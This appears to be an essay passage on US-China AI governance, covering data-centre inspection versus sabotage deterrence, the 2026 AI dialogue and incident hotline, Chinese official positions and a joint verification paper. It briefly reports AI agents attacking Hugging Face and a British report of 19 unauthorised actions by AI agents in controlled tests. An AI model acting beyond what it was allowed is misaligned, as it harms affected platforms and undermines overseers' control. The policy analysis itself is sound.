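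### When inspection helps an attacker

Rivals can use the same information for different purposes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical attacks on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues thought fear of sabotage would discourage any country from trying to dominate.

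A country whose data centres might be attacked has a reason to invite inspectors. Suppose its rival can't tell a harmless data centre from a dangerous one and has a 20 per cent chance of attacking either. Inspection would reduce that chance to 5 per cent for a harmless site and raise it to 80 per cent for a dangerous one. Only the owner of a harmless site would want inspectors, so an invitation would be good evidence that the site is harmless.

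The result changes if the rival might use its inspectors' knowledge of the site in a later, unrelated crisis, for example over Taiwan. The inspectors would know where the most valuable equipment was and which staff looked after it. If this raised a harmless site's risk of attack from 5 to 25 per cent, its owner would also be better off refusing inspection. A data centre is harder to bury than the nuclear work that Iraq moved underground after the Osirak bombing, but a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to try.

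AI Frontiers presents sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses inspection or later withdraws its permission. A rival could still slow that country's AI development by cutting off chip supplies or interfering with training. The proposals for sabotage and inspection have partly shared origins, as AI Frontiers thanks Hendrycks for suggesting the premise of whole-lab inspection. The threat of sabotage might help persuade a country to admit inspectors, but their presence would then be weaker evidence of good intentions. A country that opens its laboratories to avoid an attack might still race if the threat went away.

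Governments could probably reduce the conflict between the two uses more effectively by limiting what inspectors learn than by agreeing not to use the findings to plan an attack, since such a promise would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors could confirm how a data centre used its chips without mapping its power supply or identifying its most important staff. The broad access that makes whole-lab inspection so good at finding violations would also make it unusually useful to an attacker.

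### The hotline and the dialogue

American and Chinese officials have not negotiated anything close to this. They held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, which made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risks.

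After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a new dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington at first issued no parallel statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). Officials had a first conversation about AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

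A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither announcement included any limit on AI development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

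The incident channel resembles the crisis hotlines that OpenAI's 2023 workshop recommended, and it could matter a great deal during a serious incident. If a group of American AI agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have blamed the US government. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that rivals could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A call would give the officials another explanation to consider, although they would still need some evidence that it was true.

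Neither country can use a hotline to check whether the other is slowing down, because each government decides what to report and does so only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's other plan for the dialogue may be more useful for pacing. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries that measure danger in the same way could later agree on a limit and recognise when a model had reached it. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

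Under the September announcements, another exchange was due in or by November. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month.

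According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who watched a missile crew all year would still not know what its computers would do in a war. A limit on training runs would be easier to verify, because training runs leave physical evidence. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

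### What Chinese officials and experts want

Chinese leaders describe AI as something to develop and control at the same time. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to build a global framework by consensus. His list of measures included technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements going back to 2017. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international agreement to halt the AI race, has chosen the most encouraging examples. Xi's "monitoring" could also mean a government watching its own companies, with no foreigners involved.

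At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had earlier spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of the need to "check brakes before setting off". Because a driver who checks the brakes still intends to drive, the comparison fits a safety test before release better than a long pause.

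Chinese officials object strongly to arrangements that seem designed to exclude China. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions the same day. In June a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily had warned against an "AI Iron Curtain", as the South China Morning Post reported, and argued that the two countries could compete and cooperate at once.

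The Chinese government may see an American proposal to slow AI development as an attempt to make a temporary lead permanent. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel also recalls that earlier talks turned into energetic exchanges of grievances. An inspection plan announced alongside new chip restrictions would probably meet the same response, even if American officials meant the two policies to be separate.

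Some Chinese experts have nonetheless called for evidence that monitoring could supply. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a British government report on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Dong asks for proof about American products in particular. An American reader could accept the principle and ask for the same proof about Chinese products.

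### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two countries might check each other's promises. It begins with past cooperation and then discusses how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, a country could replace "We will develop AI responsibly" with "We will train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations before July."

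Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, the evidence comes from people such as auditors in the first, from technical records that others can test in the second, and from chips and data centres in the third. For example, an auditor can ask why a project exists, while a power meter can take readings all night that don't depend on anyone's relationship with the staff.

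They write cautiously about the possibilities and limits of cooperation. They say the methods vary in maturity, and they expect any workable arrangement to need further testing and the involvement of both governments and companies. They present verification as a way to support shared safety commitments and prepare for more capable systems that may need stronger measures. China may find this easier to accept than a demand to stop, because it leaves the content of the commitments open.

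The paper isn't an official position, and scholars who chose to work together are likely to be more optimistic than the officials who would have to approve a deal. It may still be useful, as the seismologists' visits to Kazakhstan were. Those visits showed that experts from rival countries could run instruments together, years before their governments agreed on a test ban. Shih and colleagues want research on verification that both sides can trust, which would require Chinese and American engineers to examine the same equipment. The engineers could begin with power meters on a small cluster in a third country, where neither government has secrets to protect, and publish how much undeclared computing the meters missed.
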